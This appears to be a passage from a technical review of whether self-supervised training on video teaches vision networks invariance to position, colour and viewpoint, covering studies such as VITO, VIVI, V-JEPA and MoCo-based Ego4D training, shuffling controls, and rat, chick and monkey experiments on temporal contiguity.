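The study provides little evidence about colour or position. Every network scored near the maximum for lighting colour. With a larger share of the units (the best 25 per class), the scores rose from 93.6 to 96.0 with frame pairs and 97.7 with tracked regions, so video may add a little to what the colour changes teach. Purushwalkam and Gupta did not test shifts in position. Their clearest positive result was for viewpoint, where the network with tracked regions matched the score of MoCo v2 trained on the whole of ImageNet, which has about ten times as many images.

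### Frames, shots and whole videos

*Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) splits the signal in a video into three levels. Its method, VIVI, trained a ResNet-50 on 3.7 million YouTube videos sampled at one frame per second.

- At the frame level, the network learns to match augmented copies of one frame.
- At the shot level, it learns to match up to eight successive frames of one continuous shot, each with its own augmentation.
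- At the video level, it learns to predict the response to a shot from the responses to earlier shots in the same video, and to tell the right answer from shots in other videos.

The temporal window at the shot level is long, since eight frames at one per second span seven seconds. At the video level, the shots may show different objects. A kitchen scene may cut from a pan to a face, so the loss is lower when the network encodes what the shots have in common, such as the setting.

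Tschannen and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 19 varied tasks with 1,000 labelled images per task and averaged the accuracies. Frame-level training alone gave 59.4%. Using the frames of a shot as positive pairs raised this to 61.3%, and the video-level prediction raised it to 62.5%.

They then replaced the augmentations with AutoAugment, a set of image changes that another group had tuned on labelled ImageNet photographs. The three averages became 61.8%, 62.8% and 63.0%, so the gain from learning across time fell from 3.1 points to 1.2. Better augmentations could therefore provide much of what the networks had learned from shots and videos. The frame-level network also trained on only one frame from each video, so it had far fewer distinct images than the others, which may account for some of the remaining gain.

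Eight of the tasks test scene layout, such as counting objects or estimating their distance. VIVI averaged 59.1% on these, compared with 56.4% for the frame-level method trained on ImageNet. A network that had discarded position would be a poor starting point for such tasks, but fine-tuning can rebuild lost information, so these scores are weak evidence of what the pre-trained layers discarded.

Tschannen and colleagues came closer to a test of invariance with ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of neighbouring video frames built by Shankar and colleagues. They tested a version of VIVI trained on all the ImageNet labels as well as the videos. It classified 62.2% of anchor frames correctly (pm-0), and for 46.3% of anchors it classified both the anchor and all its neighbours correctly (pm-10). A purely supervised network scored 68.0% and 49.9%. VIVI's score dropped less between the two measures, by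 15.9 points against 18.1, but only because it recognised fewer of the anchors. Tschannen and colleagues note that the difference between the two drops is within the margin of error.

### VITO and its ablations

A few years later, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) reported better scores on the same test with their method VITO, in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*. VITO draws three frames at random from a 2.56-second clip, augments each one and trains a ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss. Two frames are about 0.85 seconds apart on average. The negatives come only from other videos, so the loss never pushes apart two frames of the same clip.

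VITO also changes how the network summarises a frame for the loss. Ordinary contrastive methods average each feature map over all positions. VITO instead computes a weighted average at two depths of the ResNet, using weights learned by a small extra network, so the loss can depend mostly on the parts of a frame that are likely to persist and to distinguish its video from others.

Parthasarathy and colleagues used ImageNet labels to choose their training videos, although the training loss uses no labels. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they retrieved 5,000 clips whose titles named the category. They then ran a classifier trained on ImageNet labels over the first 100 frames of each clip, and kept the clip only if the classifier's top prediction matched the category in at least one frame. This left 1.18 million of the 5 million clips.

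Each experiment varied one ingredient to test whether it mattered, then measured how well the fine-tuned network could outline objects in the PASCAL photographs. The score is mean intersection over union, the percentage overlap between predicted and true outlines.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Smallest crop 40% of the frame instead of 8% | +1.7 |
| Clips of 2.56 seconds instead of 1.28 | +1.0 |
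| Learned weights at one depth | +0.2 |
| Learned weights at two depths instead of one | +1.0 |

Lengthening the clips from 2.56 to 3.2 seconds gave slightly worse results. The effect of clip length is the study's best evidence that time matters, because only the range of gaps between frames changed while the augmentations stayed the same. Gentler crops helped more than adjusting clip length. Two crops that each cover 8% of a wide video frame may contain different objects, such as a couch in one and a table in the other.

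On the curated videos, VITO scored 75.5, compared with 72.8 for a similar contrastive method that treated the frames as single images. The 2.7-point difference combines the effects of longer gaps in time, gentler crops and learned weights. In separate comparisons, the crops added 1.7 points and the weights about 1.2, together slightly more than the full difference. Such effects seldom add up exactly, so time may still have contributed, but these runs don't isolate its share. The choice of videos mattered about as much. VITO scored 73.6 when trained on AudioSet and 71.8 on YouTube-8M, two large collections without this curation.

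Outlining objects requires a network to know where they are, so these ablations show what makes the pre-training useful, not what makes the network invariant. Parthasarathy and colleagues also never trained without colour changes. They shifted brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in 80% of frames and converted 20% to greyscale, so any tolerance of colour changes in VITO may come entirely from these alterations.

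The test on neighbouring frames is more informative. Here the ResNet stayed frozen after pre-training, except in the supervised case, where it had already trained on the labels. A linear readout learned the classes from ImageNet photographs.

| Pre-training | ImageNet photographs | pm-0 | pm-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 76.1% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| DINO, ImageNet | 75.3% | 65.2% | 52.0% |
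| VIVI, YouTube videos | 62.6% | 57.9% | 36.5% |
| CycleContrast, video frames | 55.6% | 50.4% | 30.1% |
| VITO, curated videos | 66.2% | 70.6% | 57.2% |

VITO had the best scores on both video measures, although it was ten points behind the supervised network on photographs. Its 2.9-point lead on anchor frames (pm-0) is about the size of the sampling error for this test, but its 4.8-point lead on pm-10 is harder to attribute to sampling error. If pm-10 rose by one point for every point of pm-0, the better anchor score would explain 2.9 of those 4.8 points, and the remaining 2 or so would reflect greater steadiness from frame to frame.

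VITO may lead because training on pairs of frames taught it to ignore the deformations and blur that occur within a clip, or because its training frames look like the test frames, whereas the supervised network learned from photographs. The scores of the network trained on single frames of the same curated videos could have shown which explanation is right, but Parthasarathy and colleagues do not report them for this test. The low scores of VIVI and CycleContrast show that training on video frames isn't enough by itself to do well on this test, although both used videos that match ImageNet's categories less closely than VITO's do.

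Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested VITO and the supervised network on ImageNet photographs with simulated fog, flash, blur and camera shake. At the highest severity, VITO's accuracy fell about 10 points less than the supervised network's. But VITO was 10 points less accurate on the clean photographs, so the two probably ended at about the same accuracy.

VITO relied less on texture than the other networks. On images with altered or missing texture, such as edge drawings, its accuracy differed from people's by 0.157, compared with 0.215 for the supervised network. The difference was 0.392 for R3M, a network trained on first-person video with a loss that also compares frames over time. R3M's readout was only 13% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its larger difference from people is probably due to the mismatch between its training videos and ImageNet.

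### Image and video objectives on equal terms

The studies above differ in data, architecture and length of training, so their scores can't be ranked. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) held all three constant by training a ViT-B/16 transformer on Kinetics-700, a set of human action videos, for 80,000 updates with each method. The image methods used single frames from the videos, and the video methods used clips of eight consecutive frames.

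In the video runs, the transformer processed each frame separately, and a second module, the temporal neck, combined the frames. For tasks on still images, Englert and Dubbelman discarded the neck and trained a small readout on the frozen image transformer. They compared three objectives, each in an image and a video form: reconstructing hidden pixels (MAE), predicting the features of hidden regions (JEPA) and removing added noise (diffusion).

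| Objective | ImageNet, trained on frames | ImageNet, trained on clips | Camera rotation, trained on frames | Camera rotation, trained on clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 42.7% | 23.6% | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| JEPA | 48.3% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 83.8% |
| Diffusion | 25.0% | 17.4% | 84.7% | 88.6% |

The image form did better than the video form in 16 of 18 comparisons on still images, across classification, outlining objects and estimating depth. The other two, both for diffusion, were a tie and a near-tie. DINOv2, which trains a network to give matching responses to different crops of one image, beat all of these models, with 62.2% on ImageNet. The video form did better in all six comparisons on judging how the camera had turned and moved between frames.

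The advantage on camera pose came from the temporal neck, at least for MAE. Without the pre-trained neck, the clip-trained image transformer's rotation accuracy fell from 90.7% to 84.4%, below the 86.2% of its frame-trained counterpart. It also fell behind the frame-trained model on the other four video measures. The image transformer, which processes single images, had therefore learned little about geometry from the clips. An experimenter measuring invariance layer by layer should state whether the layers belong to the image transformer or to the neck.

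Englert and Dubbelman ranked objectives by usefulness but didn't measure invariance, which would have required transforming an image and comparing the network's responses before and after. High classification scores don't imply invariance, since a readout can classify well even if responses shift with position, as in the earlier example of the pixel layer. Estimating camera pose even requires responses that change with viewpoint, because a response that stayed the same as the camera turned would contain no information about the turn. The high pose scores therefore suggest that the video networks preserve information about viewpoint. DINOv2's lower score of 45.2% on rotation is consistent with it discarding that information, but a readout could also fail because the information is there in a form it can't use.

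None of the video objectives in Englert and Dubbelman's study rewards similar responses to nearby frames. The results cover masked prediction and denoising, but the study did not test methods like VITO. The training budget was short by the standards of the field, and Englert and Dubbelman limit their claims to it. At ordinary frame rates, eight consecutive frames also last only about a third of a second, in which little changes. The study found that DINOv2 and the video form of MAE can complement each other, with a network trained on both reaching 62.7% on ImageNet and 81.6% on camera rotation.

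### Large video models under damage and reversal

Current large video models learned from far more footage. V-JEPA 2, for example, trained on over a million hours of internet video. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, 2026) compared it and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, with two models of similar size: VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing pixels, and VideoPrism, which learns both by matching videos with text and by masked prediction. They froze all four networks and trained the same kind of small readout on each, using Something-Something V2's clips of people handling objects.

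Alrasheed and colleagues then damaged the test clips with noise, snow, blur and other effects at three strengths. V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every strength and kept the most accuracy on five of the six kinds of damage. They attribute this to the training target, since training a network to predict features instead of pixels does not reward it for representing noise.

Their most useful result for anyone measuring invariance is that a network's responses can stay almost the same while its accuracy falls sharply. They blanked out random blocks of each clip and compared each network's response with its response to the intact clip. At the harshest setting, the cosine similarity for VideoPrism stayed above 0.98, which looks like near-perfect invariance, but its accuracy fell to 2.7%, compared with 0.6% for guessing among the 174 classes. V-JEPA 2.1's responses changed much more, yet its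 accuracy was 46.1%. VideoPrism resembles layer P in the earlier example, and Biscione and Bowers' corrected score would probably have detected the problem without a classifier.

Alrasheed and colleagues also played clips backwards, which turns pushing something from left to right into moving it from right to left. They scored each network by multiplying the share of changed answers that switched to the opposite action by the distance between the network's responses to the two versions (1 minus their cosine similarity). The V-JEPA networks scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism, so the feature-prediction objective had not made the V-JEPA networks invariant to the order of events.

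These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the published networks also differ in training videos, resolution and clip length. Alrasheed and colleagues also tested the original V-JEPA, which was trained on about a tenth as much data as V-JEPA 2 and performed almost as well. The amount of data is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the content of the data still might.

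### Viewpoint, and the price of steadiness

Purushwalkam and Gupta argued for training on video on the grounds that training on photographs leaves a network sensitive to viewpoint. Newer networks trained on photographs have weakened that argument. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well networks outline the parts of an object from angles they were not shown. DINOv3 did best, followed by DINOv2 and DINO, which also ranked above networks trained to match images with text, such as SigLIP2. All three DINO networks learned from still images, without any training aimed at viewpoint. DINO did better when the reference images covered several angles, and DINOv2 did better when there was only one.

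*MV-JEPA* (2026) describes further training of V-JEPA 2, which had already learned from a million hours of video, to match the same points across different camera views. Matching improved, while recognition of actions and objects stayed almost the same. The improvement suggests that the original training had not taught the model everything about viewpoint.

A network that learns to respond more steadily over time can lose the ability to tell objects apart. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took networks pre-trained on images and measured the distance between their responses to frames of the same video, which should be small, and to different videos, which should be large. The two distances tended to rise and fall together. To address this, they froze the image network and trained a single extra layer on video, with one loss term that rewards steady responses and another,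 weighted by λ, that keeps the responses close to the original ones.

In a simplified version of the problem, they work out what this layer does. If σ is the variance between frames along some direction of the response, the best layer multiplies that direction by

√(1 − σ/2λ), or by 0 if σ is larger than 2λ.

With λ = 1, a direction with a variance of 0.2 keeps 95% of its size, one with a variance of 1 keeps 71%, and one with a variance of 2.5 disappears. The layer is a soft version of slow feature analysis. If position changes a great deal between frames and identity doesn't, the layer suppresses position first. After five passes through the video data, the extra layer improved results on video tasks for all eight image networks that Liu and colleagues tried.

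Liu and colleagues also found that a network can minimise a loss meant to teach invariance without learning that invariance. Their loss starts from a patch in one frame, steps to the most similar patches in another frame, steps back, and rewards the network for returning to the starting patch. This should require recognising the same thing in both frames, but the loss fell to its minimum even when the second frame came from an unrelated video. The network was using the location code that a transformer adds to each patch's input to return to the starting patch. They fixed this by stretching and cropping the location codes for the return step. A quick check for any loss of this kind is to train a network on frames from mismatched videos, where the loss should stay high.

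### Learning from one continuous stream

The video methods discussed so far learned from shuffled collections of many separate videos, whereas an animal or a robot with a camera gets one long stream. Training on frames in the order they arrive usually lowers the network's performance. *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) reports the drop for three methods, including VideoMAE, and reduces it by making successive updates to the weights less alike.

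Training on successive video frames harms contrastive methods most. Their loss assumes that the images in a batch all show different things, so it pushes apart near-duplicate frames of one scene (*Memory Storyboard*, 2025).

In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) pre-trained a small vision transformer from scratch on overlapping windows of successive frames from a 12-hour video of a walk through London, then fine-tuned it on labelled photographs. Without pre-training, the network reached 71.9% on ImageNet. Pre-training with the contrastive method MoCo v3 lowered this to 68.7%, DINO raised it slightly to 72.7%, and MAE, which reconstructs each image separately, raised it to 77.1%.

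The StreamMAE paper traced MAE's remaining difficulty to frames that look alike within a batch. MAE did as well as with ordinary training when ImageNet was shuffled once and fed through the same overlapping windows, so the overlap between successive batches did no harm. StreamMAE modifies MAE by adding colour changes, training on a random quarter of each window and often picking crops where the image has just changed. With a larger transformer, it raised the accuracy of a small readout on the frozen network from 37.3% to 47.1%, compared with 46.4% for MAE trained on the same frames in random order.

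These are measures of transfer. Martinović and colleagues did not test whether any layer ignored shifts, colour or viewpoint, and the colour changes would confound a test of colour invariance. Their results give some evidence about how much a network can learn from small changes between neighbouring frames. Keeping four times as many frames per second from the same walk gave no gain on ImageNet and lowered the score for outlining objects in street scenes from 69.0 to 65.2. Adding 13 hours of new walks raised it to 72.5, while a second pass through the first 12 hours raised it to only 70.3.

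## Showing that temporal order caused the effect

When a network does better after pre-training on video, the gain may come from the individual frames, from the augmentations or simply from having been trained at all. To show that temporal order caused the gain, an experimenter needs control networks that each lack one of these factors but are otherwise identical.

"Temporal order" is a loose term for what these losses depend on. In a loss that pulls neighbouring frames together, only closeness in time can matter, because a film played backwards gives the same positive pairs. Straightening depends on the sequence of frames but not on its direction, because a straight path is still straight when reversed. Direction matters only for a few tasks, such as Jenni and Jin's classification of playback direction.

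### What each control removes

| Control | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | All pre-training | The architecture and the starting weights |
| Frames in random order | Closeness in time | Every picture |
| Pixels rearranged within each frame | Shapes | The order of the frames and the number of bright pixels in each |
| Frames and pixels both rearranged | Closeness in time and shapes | The overall mix of bright and dark pixels |
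| Single frames, augmented twice | Change over time | Every picture, and a training signal that works |
| A range of temporal windows | Nothing, but the gap between paired frames varies | Every picture and the augmentations |

Pixels can be rearranged the same way in every frame or differently in each frame, and the two methods remove different structure. In a film where one bright pixel crosses a row of four, using the same rearrangement throughout might make the bright pixel visit positions 3, 1, 4 and 2 on every crossing. A network that connects every pixel to every unit could learn this film as easily as the original, because each pixel still lights up at a fixed moment. A convolutional network would find it harder, because its filters look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. If each frame gets its own random rearrangement, the bright pixel jumps about at random, and the result is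 the same as showing the frames of this film in random order.

Rearranging the pixels separately in each frame still leaves a slowly changing signal in a richer film. When a retinal wave swells and dies away, the number of active pixels rises and falls smoothly however the pixels are arranged, so a slowness objective could still teach a network to respond to total activity. Shuffling the order of the frames as well removes this signal.

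Ligeralde and colleagues shuffled the frames and the pixels of retinal waves, separately and together. Training a network on each of these versions and on the original film gives four networks, and comparing them can show whether frame order matters because it links shapes. Suppose accuracy is 60% with the original film, 50% with shuffled frames, 45% with shuffled pixels and 44% with both. Frame order then adds 10 points when the pictures are intact and 1 point when they are not, so nearly all of its benefit comes from linking recognisable patterns.

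### Why plain shuffling is a weak control

Shuffling the frames of a long film turns most positive pairs into two unrelated pictures. The network then learns nothing useful from a contrastive loss, so shuffling harms it more than losing information about time alone would.

Suppose that each image has n candidate partners, of which one is the positive. The network's similarities turn into shares p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1, and the loss is −log of the positive's share. If shuffling has picked the positive at random, every candidate is equally likely to be the right answer, and the expected loss is

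−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ ≥ log n.

The two sides are equal only when all the shares are 1/n. So the best a network can do is make every candidate equally similar to the image, as a collapsed network does. In a batch of 128 images, each with 127 candidates, the lowest possible expected loss is log 127, or 4.84. A network could get below it by memorising which frames were paired, unless the experimenter reshuffles the pairs after every pass through the data.

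The shuffled control may therefore score poorly either because the network needed closeness in time to learn the invariance or because it had nothing to learn from. The same ambiguity affects slow feature analysis, where every feature in the eight-frame film was equally slow once the frames were in random order.

Single frames with augmentations make a fairer control than shuffled frames, because two altered copies of one frame are a meaningful pair. Suppose a readout reaches 70% after training on neighbouring frames, 64% on augmented single frames and 20% on shuffled frames. Training on neighbouring frames then gains 50 points over the shuffled control, but the augmented control suggests that only 6 of those points come from time and the other 44 from having a workable training signal.

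If random crops already bring a layer of the augmented control close to the maximum score on a position test, video can't raise the score much, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network learned nothing about position from temporal order. Both networks in a comparison should use the same augmentations, and at least one pair should use augmentations that don't include the change under test. For a position test, these might be noise and small changes of brightness.

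Milder shuffles are also useful. Shuffling frames only within each clip removes the smooth movement but keeps the positive pairs meaningful, as in the last row of the eight-frame example, where slowness still favoured identity. For any shuffle, the report should include evidence that the control trained: a loss well below log n, a participation ratio that has not fallen towards 1, and a readout that outperforms the one on an untrained network.

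### Transformers trained on retinal waves

The clearest layer-by-layer test of shuffling on a deep network is *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*. Pandey, Wood and Wood used transformers because a convolutional network has local filters and a field of view that grows with depth even before training. A transformer's first layer can combine information from anywhere in the image, so a layered organisation has to come from training.

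They trained networks with four, five and six layers on 64 × 64 pixel frames from a simulator set to imitate the retinal waves of chicks. The training sets ranged from 10,000 to 160,000 frames, and the largest covers about four and a half hours of waves. The contrastive loss treated frames from the same three-frame (300-millisecond) window as positive pairs. They trained each network three times with different starting weights, then froze the networks and made three measurements at every layer.

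**Edges.** The test images were striped patterns at ten orientations, 10 degrees apart. Pandey, Wood and Wood compared each layer's matrix of similarities with an ideal one in which similarity halves with every 10-degree step, so patterns 10 degrees apart score 0.5 and those 20 degrees apart score 0.25. The early layers matched this ideal after training, but no layer of an untrained network did.

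The next test compared shape with colour, using 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. A layer's shape score is the average similarity between objects of the same shape but different colours, and its colour score is the average similarity between objects of the same colour but different shapes. Untrained networks grouped the objects by colour, while trained networks grouped them by shape, most strongly in the later layers. A second set of more realistic objects gave the same result.

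A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that affects its response. It was estimated by calculating how strongly each input pixel influenced a group of central units, then measuring how widely that influence spread. The spread grew steadily from layer to layer in trained networks but hardly grew in untrained ones.

All three patterns appeared at every network size and became stronger with more training frames. But networks trained on waves with the frames out of order were much like untrained networks, with no edge sensitivity in their early layers, no shape sensitivity in their later ones and little growth in their receptive fields.

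The control's resemblance to an untrained network is what the argument about log n predicts for a loss with random positive pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network needed temporal closeness or just some training signal. A control trained on single frames with augmentations could have distinguished the two, but Pandey, Wood and Wood didn't include one. If that network had also developed edges and shapes, the patterns would have come from the pictures of waves and not from their movement.

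The windows, and the frames within them, were shuffled after every pass through the data, but the description also leaves unclear whether frames moved between windows. If they did, the positive pairs became unrelated. If each window kept its own three frames, the positive pairs stayed the same, since the loss doesn't depend on the order inside a window, and scrambling changed mainly the negatives. In the unscrambled condition, a batch of 128 successive frames spans about 13 seconds, so the negatives often show the same wave, or one like it, a moment later. Scrambled batches contain frames from the whole film, which are easier to tell apart. The scrambled result might therefore reflect the difficulty of the negatives as well as the smoothness of the movement.

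None of the three measurements tests invariance to position. A unit can respond alike to an object in two places only if its receptive field covers both, so growing receptive fields make this invariance possible. But a unit with a large receptive field can still be very sensitive to position.

### Grouping by shape when the training film had no colour

The waves contain no colour, so the loss never rewarded the network for ignoring changes in hue, even though the shape result looks like colour invariance.

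A more likely explanation is that training strengthened the network's response to patterns of light and dark but left its response to colour much as it was. The first layer computes a weighted sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. If the wave frames enter the network as three identical channels, the three weights receive the same gradient and so change by the same amount. Training then changes their average, which determines the response to brightness, but the differences between them, which determine the response to hue, keep their random starting values. Later layers train only on responses to black and white patterns.

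Shape and colour scores are also relative, so a layer with a high shape score can still be sensitive to colour. Suppose a layer gives pairs of objects an average similarity of 0.6 if they share a shape, 0.3 if they share only a colour and 0.1 if they share neither. The layer groups objects by shape, and its similarities have a correlation of 0.92 with an ideal shape matrix (1 for the same shape, 0 for different shapes). But sharing a colour still triples the similarity of two objects with different shapes.

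The experiment therefore supports a change in emphasis from colour to contour, which occurred without any experience of coloured objects. To show colour invariance, an experimenter would have to shift the hue of each object by increasing amounts at constant brightness, compute the corrected similarity at each layer, and train a readout to identify the colour. If the readout still works on the later layers, the network has kept that information. The result also matters for films of moving shapes, whose colours never change either. A network that is less sensitive to colour after training on such a film hasn't necessarily learned this from the changes in the film.

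### Varying the temporal window

An experimenter can vary the maximum time between the two frames of a positive pair instead of destroying the order of the frames. Every setting, including zero, then has meaningful pairs. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, using film that resembles what people see.

The study used 64 million frames, sampled at roughly five per second, from Ego4D, a collection of about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Eye-trackers had recorded the wearer's gaze in only 45 hours of the video, so a model predicted it for the rest. Each 540 × 540 frame was cropped to a 224 × 224 pixel square around the point of gaze. The study trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 transformer for one pass through the data, using MoCo v3 with its usual crops and colour changes. Each frame was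 paired with another from the same recording, at most a set number of seconds away. When this limit was zero, each frame was paired with a differently augmented copy of itself, which is the augmented single-frame control.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear readouts on the frozen networks, averaged over several data sets for each kind of task. "Category" means naming ordinary kinds of object, "fine-grained" means telling apart similar kinds such as models of car, and "instance" means recognising the same individual object in another position or against another background.

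| Network and task | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, category | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| ResNet-50, fine-grained | 34.9 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 38.4 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-50, instance | 57.9 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| ResNet-50, scene | 40.3 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| ViT-B/16, category | 48.5 | 48.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 46.3 |
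| ViT-B/16, fine-grained | 50.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| ViT-B/16, instance | 64.6 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| ViT-B/16, scene | 36.5 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 41.5 |

Instance recognition gained most, by 9.1 points for the ResNet-50 at three seconds and 5.4 points for the transformer at two. One of its three data sets, COIL100, comes close to testing online invariance. The readout was trained on one image of each of 100 objects, then tested on 71 other images of each object at different orientations. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 80.1% for the ResNet-50 between zero and three seconds, and from 78.8% to 87.5% for the transformer. Since the augmentations were the same at every setting, this is good evidence that pairing frames over time made the networks more tolerant of changes in an object's orientation.

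The exception is category recognition with the transformer, where every window above zero did worse than augmentations alone. The loss grew with the length of the window, from 0.3 points at one second to 2.3 points at five, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't know why. Comparing only the complete method with the usual baseline would have hidden this, because the complete method, which combined gaze-centred squares with a one-second window, beat training on augmented whole frames by half a point. The sweep shows that the window lowered accuracy slightly, so the gain must have come from the squares.

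Differences of about a point in the table mean little, because each setting seems to be a single training run. On Core50, a set of objects filmed against changing backgrounds, the ResNet-50 scored 24.1% at two seconds, 28.3% at three, 24.1% at four and 28.0% at five, and this variation is probably due to chance. Picking the best window for each task from the same scores also overstates the method's benefit. If the window were fixed in advance at one second, the gains over a zero-second window would be 6.5 and 4.0 points for instance recognition, still well beyond that variation. As with VITO's clips, the benefit mostly levels off or declines after a few seconds.

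The content of the window matters as much as its length. People move their eyes about three times a second, so two frames three seconds apart may be centred on different objects. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues used only pairs of frames with no fast eye movement between them, all three kinds of object recognition improved. Frames centred on the gaze also gave better results than frames cropped at the centre, by 4.2 points on instance recognition for the ResNet-50. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* describes a similar comparison using the recorded eye movements of 38 toddlers. Training with these eye movements gave better object recognition than training with random ones or none, for two different time-based losses.

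Pairs that cross from one object to another can also teach the network which objects share a context, as in the earlier experiment with joined clips of household objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured how closely each network's similarities between objects matched the objects' tendency to appear together in photographs (1 is a perfect match). The match rose from 0.41 with a window of zero to about 0.48 with temporal pairs for the transformer, but barely changed for the ResNet-50. If a test looked only for a difference from the zero-second control, this rise would count as evidence for an effect of time even if the network had become no more tolerant of any transformation.

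### Animals raised with broken sequences

Neuroscientists have also disrupted temporal order in living animals, where researchers don't choose a loss function. These experiments test whether a brain uses closeness in time to build tolerance, so they are only indirect evidence about what a particular network learns. They are useful here mainly for their controls, which are in some ways better than those in the network studies.

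Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved*, ran the shuffling control on young rats. According to SISSA's *Vision* (2020), a press release from their institute, they showed one group videos every day and the other group the same videos with the frames in random order. The second group had markedly fewer shift-tolerant complex cells, and those that remained worked less well. Simple cells, which respond to an edge at one position, developed normally.

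This is stronger evidence than a drop in every measure would be, because the simple cells were spared. Shuffled video was still good enough to develop part of the visual cortex, so a general failure to learn can't explain the missing complex cells. The transformers trained on scrambled waves lost their edge sensitivity along with everything else, so a general failure to learn can't be ruled out for them.

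The difference also suggests that the rats learned edges in some way that doesn't need time. *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* shows one possibility. Its model learns which features are present in a video and how each one currently looks, and it assumes that different features vary independently. Trained on shuffled frames, it learned poorer features overall, but many still resembled simple cells, because the assumption of independence supplied a training signal by itself. A network trained only to match pairs of frames has no equivalent signal. The paper also cites cats raised under a strobe light flashing eight times a second, whose simple cells kept their spatial structure but responded to wider regions.

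Besides changing its associations, shuffling a video makes it flicker violently, and the flicker alone could affect how cells develop. Some tolerance may also predate the experiment. Dähne and colleagues predicted from their model of retinal waves that some animals could have complex cells at birth or soon after, which might partly explain why shuffling reduced the number of complex cells without eliminating them.

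Chicks allow tighter control of early experience, because an experimenter can decide everything they see from the moment they hatch. Wood and Wood (2018), in *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects*, raised newborn chicks with a virtual object that either moved smoothly or changed without smooth transitions. Chicks raised with the smooth object recognised it from new viewpoints and told it apart from other objects, while the other chicks were worse at both. An earlier paper, *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, also found that non-smooth objects impaired recognition.

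Smoothness helps chicks learn to recognise objects, but they can manage with very little of it. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, chicks saw only three images of one object, 15 degrees apart, whereas chicks in earlier experiments had seen animations at 24 frames a second. Many still recognised the object from new viewpoints. The word "requires" in the title of the 2018 paper therefore overstates the evidence.

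The manipulation in the chick experiments also differs slightly from shuffling a film of many objects. A chick that lives with a single object sees it in every frame, so shuffling removes the small steps between views, but successive views still show the same object. This corresponds to shuffling within a clip, which would not affect a loss that pairs any two frames of one clip. If chicks nevertheless learn less from the non-smooth object, their learning probably depends on successive views resembling each other, as a model's would if its loss paired only frames very close in time.

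### Swapping instead of shuffling

The most instructive design uses consistently wrong pairs instead of random ones. Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons prefer particular objects and tolerate changes in their position.

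*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes the procedure. An object appeared above or below the point where the monkey was looking, and the monkey moved its eyes to it. At one of the two positions, the experimenters swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement, so object P in the periphery was always followed by object N at the centre of gaze, and N by P. At the other position, the object stayed the same. If the brain links whatever comes close together in time, a neuron that prefers P should start to lose its preference for P over N, but only at the swap position.

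As predicted, neurons lost some of their preference for P over N at the swap position, and in some cases reversed it, but did not show the same change at the control position. The effect was significant in single neurons after an hour of exposure. For each neuron, the same two objects appeared equally often at both positions, so neither the pictures nor the amount of experience can explain the difference.

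Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation in Inferior Temporal Cortex*, found that a similar manipulation changed size tolerance by about as much and worked without eye movements. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, built a model of how such neurons change and used it to predict how people's object recognition would change after similar experience. The predictions were largely right in direction, magnitude and timing.

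Most of these experiments damage a tolerance that already exists. *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance* points out that they link views of different objects, whereas ordinary experience links views of the same object. This damage makes it plausible that linking views of the same object built the tolerance, but the 2010 experiments are more direct evidence because they also produced new tolerance in some neurons.

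The effect may not extend to every stage of vision, either. In *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity*, Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2019) repeatedly showed eight rats one striped pattern followed by another with stripes of a different width. For one width, the orientation also changed. Neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the change of orientation, but their preference for particular orientations stayed as tolerant of stripe width as before. This is compatible with the results of Matteucci and Zoccolan, who tested tolerance to position after altering whole videos in early life, but it suggests that the timing, amount and kind of exposure all matter.

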